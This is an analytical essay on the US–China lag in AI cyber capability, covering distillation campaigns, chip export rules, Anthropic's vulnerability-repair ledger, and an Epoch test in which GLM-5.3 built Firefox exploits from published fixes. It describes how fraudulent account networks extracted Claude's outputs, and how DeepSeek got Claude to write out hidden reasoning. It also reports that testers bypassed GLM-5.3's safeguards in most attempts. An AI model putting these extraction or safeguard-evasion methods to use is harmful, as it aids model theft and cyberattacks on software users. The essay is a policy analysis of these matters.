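Scaling laws describe what happens when everything else stays equal, so they do not by themselves show that the country with more chips must lead. A developer with better methods can reach the same ability with less computing power. Amodei's conclusion therefore also depends on Chinese methods not being better than American ones by enough to make up for having fewer chips. That is plausible, since good methods tend to spread in both directions.

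### A similar lag without distillation

Eighteen months earlier, Amodei had explained a similar lag without relying on distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei judged that V3, the model underlying R1, performed nearly as well as American models "7-10 months older" and had cost a good deal less to train. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and assumed that it had trained V3 as its paper described.

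His explanation in 2025 was that training costs fall quickly for everyone. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so leading American models from the previous year should have become three to four times cheaper to reproduce. V3 was also worse than those models, and he generously put the gap at a factor of two in computing power. Together, these factors imply a training cost about eight times lower, which he thought DeepSeek had at best achieved.

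RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) gives a slower rate. Over 12 years, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, cutting it by a factor of 2.8 a year.

Either rate can be used to calculate a lag. Suppose the leader trains with *k* times as much computing power as the follower, both use the same methods, and the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. The follower then has enough computing power to match the leader's model after log *k* / log *r* years.

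| Leader's computing power, relative to the follower's | Lag at Amodei's rate | Lag at RAND's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 6 months | 8 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 27 months |

At Amodei's rate, a follower with half to a quarter of the leader's computing power would trail by six to twelve months without copying anything, the same range he gave in April 2026. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. That ratio implies a lag of six to ten months, close to the seven to ten he observed.

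The agreement is partly luck, because a company doesn't use all its chips to train one model. Amodei noted that developers need many of them to work out the ideas behind a model, and that a large model sometimes takes more than one try. A follower that already knows which approach worked can skip some of that work, so it may get closer to the leader than one would expect from its share of the chips.

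Amodei also expected export controls to widen the difference in chips greatly. If American companies now train with ten times as much computing power as Moonshot, falling training costs alone would leave Moonshot 20 to 27 months behind. To trail by only six months, it would have to cut its computing needs by a further factor of five or six. Distillation or better engineering could make that possible. But if Moonshot has a third as much computing power as the leaders, there is little left for distillation to explain. The dispute is hard to settle mainly because outsiders don't know the true ratio.

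### How distillation works

A developer starts with a "student" model that it has already trained on a large body of general text. It writes prompts that call for the skill it wants, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model and saves the answers. It then discards the poor answers and trains the student to produce the good ones when given the same prompts. This process uses only the teacher's answers, not its weights.

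AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

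The teacher model can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek's accounts asking Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student learns from its own attempts. Developers also prompt the teacher to write tasks for the student to practise on. A student trained on such grades could in principle surpass its teacher on problems where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, so Amodei's claim that distillation can't produce an equal model is a little too strong.

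Some American companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reasoning may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

Distillation works best for skills that many prompts can draw out, such as coding or using software tools. It transfers much less of the broad knowledge that a model gets from its first stage of training. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If each contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion, whereas developers train large models on trillions. A model trained this way must therefore already be strong, and building a strong model takes a lot of computing power. AsiaOne reports that distillation can neither reproduce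 a leading model's full abilities nor remove the need for advanced chips.

Distillation also requires access to the model being copied. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Chinese developers had no ordinary way to distill it. Their first chance to copy a model of its class came on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 went on sale, but Fable's filters blocked the cyber skills that mattered most. If the lag is short because of distillation, withholding Mythos lengthened it by about two months.

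### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In its February 2026 post, it said Chinese developers bought access from resellers running large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts between them.

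The largest accusations concern Alibaba. In a 10 June letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab for the largest known attack of this kind on the company (Reuters: Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a much higher figure, which Anthropic published in September, and a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

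| Accused company | Period or publication | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 post | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 post | over 3.4 million | part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 post | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
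| Alibaba, September report | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The June figure works out at about 1,150 exchanges per account and the September figure at about 43,000, so Anthropic probably counted a different set of accounts for each.

The June letter described distillation as a way for China to reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. The connection is indirect, because Alibaba seems to have copied weaker models. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos-class models. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another site's news story, says that Alibaba's campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and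 4.7. Copying Opus could help a developer catch up with Opus, but the developer would still need another way to match Mythos.

The US government made its own accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April saying that actors based mostly in China had used proxy accounts to copy American models. On 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between access methods and avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this.

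Fable cannot be the source of most of Kimi K3's ability. Because Anthropic switched Fable off for more than two weeks in June, Moonshot had only about 18 days of ordinary access to it before releasing Kimi K3. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes much longer than that, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training. The charge may still be true, and Anthropic says Moonshot had been copying earlier Claude models for months.

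The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three named in February had responded publicly by the time it was published. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before publication. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. AsiaOne reports that Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

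Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios says legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation. The American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and the copying of competitors' models.

The copying probably took place. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it gains commercially if governments act against these rivals. But OpenAI also told a House committee in February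 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports.

How much the copying helped is much less clear. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and neither side is neutral.

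The number of exchanges doesn't predict which company has the best model. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, and Moonshot had more than 20 times as many as DeepSeek, but in 2026 Moonshot and DeepSeek made stronger models than MiniMax. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic could count only exchanges from the accounts it caught, and the companies may also have copied OpenAI's models. Still, if copying were the main source of ability, the companies that copied most should have done better.

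A more direct test would compare the models themselves. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a distilled model often has mannerisms similar to its teacher's, and he hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test. Such a test could show whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, but not how good K3 would have been without them.

The best evidence that copying matters is a delayed release at Z.ai after copying became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If Z.ai had gained nothing from copying, the safeguards could not have delayed it. But this explanation comes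 from one anonymous source, and a company that is late has a reason to blame others.

### Whether filtered answers explain Kimi K3's weak exploits

Kimi K3 was good at coding in July but completed no exploits on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain the contrast. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers, the training data would have included many examples of ordinary programming but few of advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests for those.

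This is a reasonable account of K3 on its own, but other models' results count against it. GPT-5.5 had done little better on the same benchmark in the spring, and nobody suggests that OpenAI made it by copying a filtered Claude. Writing exploits was hard for almost every model at the time, including those excellent at coding.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of whether filtered answers held K3 back, because it is the same underlying model with more training. Its score on Moonshot's own exploit test more than doubled in three months, even without the security material Moonshot had removed from its training, and AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking networks. If filtered answers had been the obstacle, it should have stayed weak at exploits until Moonshot found another source of examples. Moonshot had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which does not require examples of attacks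 from a teacher model.

The question isn't settled, because AISI's ranges don't test exploit-writing and the only evidence that this skill improved comes from Moonshot. A lack of examples may well have contributed to K3's score of zero. If it did, Moonshot overcame it in about three months, so filters on American models are at most a temporary barrier to this skill.

Filters also matter less once an open-weight model is good at exploits. GLM-5.3, whose weights have been public since August, was far better at exploits than K3 by Z.ai's own figures. Any developer can use an open-weight model as a teacher without fraudulent accounts, and can remove its refusals first. There is no evidence that Moonshot did this.

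### Shared methods and Chinese engineering

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a new method can spread. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, and Amodei judged that it had essentially replicated o1. He thought this was possible because developers had so far spent little on the new kind of training, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that, but he predicted that this opportunity would disappear rapidly as the leaders spent more.

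It does not seem to have closed by October 2026. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with extra reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The company credits improvements in its software, in how it schedules practice runs and in how it checks practice tasks. It reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gains suggest that a Chinese company could still take the next step, either because it required less computing power than Amodei expected or because Moonshot had more chips.

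Chinese developers also improved methods themselves. Amodei called DeepSeek's engineering for V3 "genuine and impressive". He singled out its handling of the key-value cache, the store of earlier text that a model uses as it writes, and its use of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. Z.ai says a new design in GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November, lets a model built on 750 billion parameters match models with two to three trillion.

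Such advances help a follower catch up only while the leader lacks them. DeepSeek described its methods in a paper, and Amodei expected American companies to adopt any they hadn't already discovered. When both sides have a method, the company with more chips gains at least as much from it in absolute terms. Shared methods therefore keep the lag short but don't eliminate it.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that American controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei has answered this kind of argument by saying that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies, so a shortage could not have been the main cause of its innovations. He had a good point about DeepSeek in 2025. And even if scarcity does encourage efficiency, Chinese companies evidently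 don't think they are better off with fewer chips, since they work so hard to get more.

### Chips in other countries

Amodei's argument depends on how much computing power Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American rules keep out of China. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented computing power abroad, but it relies on the US government's account and so does not independently confirm it.

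Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported in July that Moonshot AI's next model would be significantly larger than K3 and that the company was seeking more access to Blackwell chips.

In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said he was less worried about Chinese companies using chips through a foreign cloud than about them owning chips, because the United States can cut off remote access at once, while a company with its own chips can keep training new models. He added that a company keeps the models it has already trained even after losing access, and that this use of foreign clouds would eventually have to stop, at least on a large scale.

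On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November. Within days Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

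The deal was small by the standards of the leading American AI companies. The Business Times put the rental price of Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, at $7.72 an hour in late October. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year, or somewhat more with a bulk discount. In 2025 Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. If a deal of this size matters to Moonshot, the company has stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power than its rivals, and distillation or good engineering must account for more of its success.

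People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but one of the people said the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These are the companies' own expectations, passed on anonymously, and Moonshot's is for a complete loss of access. The rule requires licences and targets large supplies, so some access may survive. Chinese companies may also find ways around it, as they did with earlier controls. But Moonshot gave up a contract, which is stronger evidence that the rule has some effect than a prediction would be.

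Less frequent releases lengthen the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a developer releases a model every *T* months, and each trails the frontier by *L* months when it comes out. The lag grows to about *L* + *T* months just before the next release, so it averages about *L* + *T*/2. Doubling *T* from six months to twelve adds three months to the average lag and six months to the longest. With less computing power, *L* would probably grow too.

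### What each cause would do to the lag

The possible causes imply different futures, although all of them produced roughly the same lag in 2026.

| Main cause of the short lag | Effect on the lag from here |
| --- | --- |
| Falling training costs and shared methods | Holds while the ratio of American to Chinese computing power stays the same |
| Distillation of closed American models | Grows as safeguards improve or companies withhold their best models; otherwise holds |
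| Chinese developers' own advances | Shrinks if they keep their methods secret, holds if they publish them |
| Chips in other countries | Grows if the November rule is effective |

AISI found that the cyber lag stayed roughly the same between July and December. That best fits the explanations based on falling costs and shared methods, but it doesn't rule out the others, because the November rule came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro and several causes could have offset one another.

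The lag is more likely to grow than shrink in 2027. American safeguards and chip rules became stricter in the second half of 2026, and people close to two leading Chinese developers reported delays or expected them. If the chip rule halved Chinese developers' computing power relative to the leaders', the lag would grow by six to eight months, according to the earlier formula.

Little of that would arrive before Amodei's forecast period ends. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the chip rule took effect, so the rule can't undo the match in network attacks. It could still affect whether a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits or in general ability by mid-April. Kimi K3's successor could be tested in time if it came out six months after K3, in mid-January 2027, but twelve months, in mid-July, would be too late. But Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro in three months by training an existing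 model further, and it could do that again without waiting for a new model.

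## Whether the time was used to repair software

Amodei said on 5 May that the lag gave defenders roughly six to twelve months to fix the flaws Mythos had found. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed repairs for 217 of the more than 5,000 flaws the company had reported to the maintainers of open-source projects. The ledger misses some repairs and excludes those that large companies made in their own products. But most of the open-source flaws were probably still unrepaired in October, when researchers showed that a Chinese open-weight model could turn newly published Firefox fixes into attacks before the fixes reached users.

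### The lag as time for repair

Amodei's argument works only if software has a limited number of flaws worth attacking. Attackers and defenders who search the same code with similar models will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who get the model first can fix them before attackers find them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes his view that "there's only so many bugs to find". He thought defenders could end up better off than before Mythos if they used the time well. He also expected developers to use such models to rewrite their code and make it safer from the start.

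The curl project's experience partly supports him. AI tools were still finding flaws in curl after hundreds of repairs, but those its team accepted from Anthropic's scanner were all low severity. However, new code brings new flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce security risks.

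Six to twelve months was short even for well-equipped defenders. On the same stage, Jamie Dimon said that JPMorganChase could probably handle the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so", according to American Banker. JPMorganChase is the largest American bank and was one of the first organisations to receive Mythos, yet Dimon's estimate was at the upper end of Amodei's range. The schools and hospitals that Amodei worried about have much smaller security teams and depend on others to repair most of the software they run.

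### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

Finding a flaw protects people only after developers repair it and users install the repaired version. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic described how it handles flaws in open-source software, which volunteers usually maintain.

| Step | Who does it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a suspected flaw | Claude | Very little |
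| Confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is | Anthropic or an outside security firm | Too few specialists |
| Report it privately | Anthropic or the firm | Some maintainers asked for fewer reports |
| Write and release a fix | The maintainers | Overwork, made worse by a flood of poor AI-written reports |
| Install the fix | Everyone who runs the software | Testing, neglect and incomplete updates |

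By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes first. The delay gives users time to update.

Anthropic said maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average can include only patched flaws, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported, so it leaves out the slow cases. Companies can move faster on their own code because they don't have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

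Installing patches adds further delay. Lichtenberg reports Dimon as saying that people used to have a week or two to apply a patch, but now "it's got to be like minutes". In October, however, the magazine that published Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a finding by the ratings company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

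### Project Glasswing's results

Glasswing's partners, eventually about 200 organisations, used Mythos Preview on their own software while Anthropic scanned open-source projects. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, which paid for finding flaws but not for people to check or repair them. Finding flaws was already the cheapest step. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so the full $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. Anthropic separately partnered with an Open Source Security Foundation project to help maintainers process reports.

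In October, Anthropic said its partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, while its own open-source scans had produced another 5,500, The Hacker News reported. Anthropic rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical. These totals count vulnerabilities found, whether or not they were repaired. The partner figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

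Large companies appear to have repaired many flaws, though the evidence is indirect. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it found in Firefox with Mythos, and Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual. In November, CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a Czech bulletin, listed 318 fixes from the software company Atlassian and 204 in Google Chrome. These companies may have found many of the flaws without Mythos, but the numbers show that a company with paid engineers can repair hundreds at a time.

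The record for open-source software is easier to follow and much worse. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first figures in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and an earlier review, both by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.

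| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those since fixed | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the 5,083 flaws reported to them, or about 4%. Dividing the repairs by all 37,966 suspected flaws gives 0.6%, but that comparison is less fair because maintainers can repair only the flaws they know about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the larger number as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone checked it.

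Even the number of repairs is uncertain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger showed 202 repairs in September, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. By November, Garrity had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, twice the ledger's count of repairs. An entry does not prove that a fix exists, though the two usually go together. Anthropic said in May that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for the repair itself. The true total could well be twice the ledger's.

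A simple calculation can relate these rates to Amodei's deadline. It counts only the 5,083 reported flaws, measures time from 7 April, and assumes that maintainers fix the same number every month.

| Rate of repair | Fixed per month | Share fixed after six months | Share fixed after twelve months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ledger's average, April to November | 32 | 4% | 7% |
| Dashboard's average, April to September | 83 | 10% | 20% |
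| Rate needed to finish in twelve months | 424 | 50% | 100% |

To finish in a year, maintainers would have had to repair the flaws about 13 times faster than the ledger's average rate, or five times faster than the dashboard's. The ledger recorded only 15 repairs between early September and early November, which is slower than its average. At that pace, about 5% of the flaws would have a fix by April 2027.

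The calculation is somewhat harsh, because Anthropic reported more than half of the 5,083 flaws after early September and many were still within the 90-day period in November. The 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May are a fairer test. Even if every repair Anthropic had counted by early September was to one of these flaws, maintainers had fixed at most 13% of them after three and a half months according to the ledger, or 26% according to the dashboard.

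Anthropic's figures overstate the danger of many of the remaining flaws. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude far more often in April, but maintainers know better how people use their software. Some reports are also wrong. By 6 November, curl's team had rejected 19 reports from Anthropic's new scanner.

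The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, although Claude may have reported some flaws twice. If VulnCheck is right, the software is in better shape than the count of 217 suggests. But it would also mean that Mythos's findings are not hard for others to reproduce, and some of those others could be attackers.

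Anthropic had said that checking and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress, and critics dispute this less than they dispute its publicity. Garrity called the ledger's figures "a staggering failure". In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws in open-source code but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Poireault. It then launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Maintainers now get reports sooner, but they have to do the checking, and they were already overloaded.

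### Attacks built from published fixes

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. By Anthropic's own account, then, defenders had a head start of less than five months, shorter than the six to twelve Amodei had forecast.

Epoch AI's measurements suggest that Anthropic declared the match a little too early. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months before its release, which was before Mythos Preview. But a model can be dangerous without matching Mythos. Anthropic's testers used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and the same methods failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes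 with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also met no resistance when it used GLM-5.3 for attacks.

Epoch staff tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix in its public code before Mozilla ships the new version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only what an outsider could have known when each Firefox version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

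GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder.

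Preparation cost much more than the attacks. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. It spent about as much on Google Chrome, but GLM-5.3 never broke in. Ament and colleagues don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

This trial is the clearest link between open-weight models and a practical threat, because GLM-5.3 did the work and anyone can download it. It shows the model's ability under test conditions, but not that criminals had done the same. Lambert points out that a working exploit is only one stage of an attack, and that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

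The result also weakens the idea that the lag is a fixed period for repair. Amodei spoke as if defenders could work through a list of flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Once attackers have one, they can learn from each published fix where the flaw is, and users are exposed until they install the fix. If a fix is in public code for seven days before its release and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the attacker has five days in which every user is vulnerable, and longer against users who update late. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough and suggest that developers keep security fixes private until release.

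Open-source projects are the most exposed, but closed-source software may soon be exposed too. The source code of Windows is not public, but Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos to work out Windows fixes from the compiled program. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do this.

### The disclosures of October 2026

That same month, so many serious vulnerabilities came to light that some people called it "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account, lists eight cases or groups of cases from about a week. They include one in a basic component of some Linux systems and a set of Linux vulnerabilities that someone posted in the wrong group chat.

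The best-known case involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. A leak made them public before fixes were ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). The flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency fixes.

GitLab, a program that companies use to store and develop code, had two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 in the same month. On 12 October, GitLab released fixes for the first flaw and 23 others. *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine* (Smith, 2026) explained that GitLab had already updated its own service, but customers who ran their own copies had to upgrade them. Ten days later, eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that those fixes did not cover the second flaw. The second flaw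 affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

Alpine Linux, a project that makes a small version of the Linux operating system, upgraded its GitLab server but remained exposed. After someone tried to break into the server, the project found that the upgrade had not removed the flaw, because part of it lay in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project rebuilt the server. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had moved even faster a month earlier, when they began exploiting another critical GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure.

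Lambert thought the cyber risks of AI models "started to materialize" in October. The case for blaming open-weight models rests mostly on timing, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public since late August. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too late to explain the wave. But the best closed models were stronger than either, and Anthropic more than doubled its own reports to open-source maintainers between early September and early November. Finding a flaw that people had overlooked for 12 years may well point to the use of AI, but it does not show which model was used or whether a defender or an attacker was running it.

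### Whether an open Mythos would have been a disaster

The warnings in April were about what would happen if Mythos reached the wrong people. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". In August, after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman also warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills are near the frontier, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

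A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that such warnings were in effect a prediction, and that the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release were evidence against it. He accepted that releasing Mythos openly in April would have led to more attacks, but he expected an "acceleration" rather than a "step change in risk".

By 30 October he was less sure of this, though he largely stood by it, and he gave more credit to people who had described a new era of instability. He now expected a costly change in how the industry handles software. He saw technology companies having to work much harder, but not public infrastructure going down. The events of October did not contradict that view, but they did make Mowshowitz's word, "chaos", look reasonable. Lambert had already called that version of the warning the more reasonable one.

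The quiet September is imperfect evidence of what an open Mythos would have done in April, because GLM-5.3 arrived after almost five months of software repairs and was probably worse at writing exploits. How much the repairs matter depends on which record one believes. If Glasswing's partners fixed tens of thousands of flaws, those repairs may partly explain the quiet, and withholding Mythos was worthwhile. If the open-source ledger is typical, most of the flaws present in April were still there when GLM-5.3 was released, and the lack of visible damage supports Lambert. A critic who says both that Glasswing fixed almost nothing and that an open Mythos would have been a disaster has to explain why GLM-5.3 did not cause one.

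One explanation is that five or six weeks is too short a test. Criminals need time to build a new model into their operations, and victims may discover a break-in months later. Another is that the damage will take a different form. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most organised cybercrime, so a private AI agent that helps with many tasks could transform it. On this view, even the weaker GLM-5.2 was a concern, and repairing the flaws that Mythos found would address only part of the danger.

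### Why the attack records cannot settle the dispute

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. This is mild evidence for Lambert's view, and VulnCheck concludes that the evidence does not support the claims of danger. But the catalogue covers flaws that defenders have made public, usually with a fix. If an attacker exploited one of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic had not yet disclosed, the count would not include it, because outsiders could not connect the attack with Mythos's findings.

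A rise in attacks would also be hard to interpret. Suppose attackers exploit one in every 200 flaws that defenders publish, which is close to VulnCheck's rate. If defenders use AI to publish twice as many flaws, the number exploited doubles, even though the attackers' tools and habits have not changed. Better attackers could cause the same increase. Flaws that attackers exploit before anyone discloses or fixes them would be better evidence of attackers' own discoveries, but defenders often learn of such attacks late or never.

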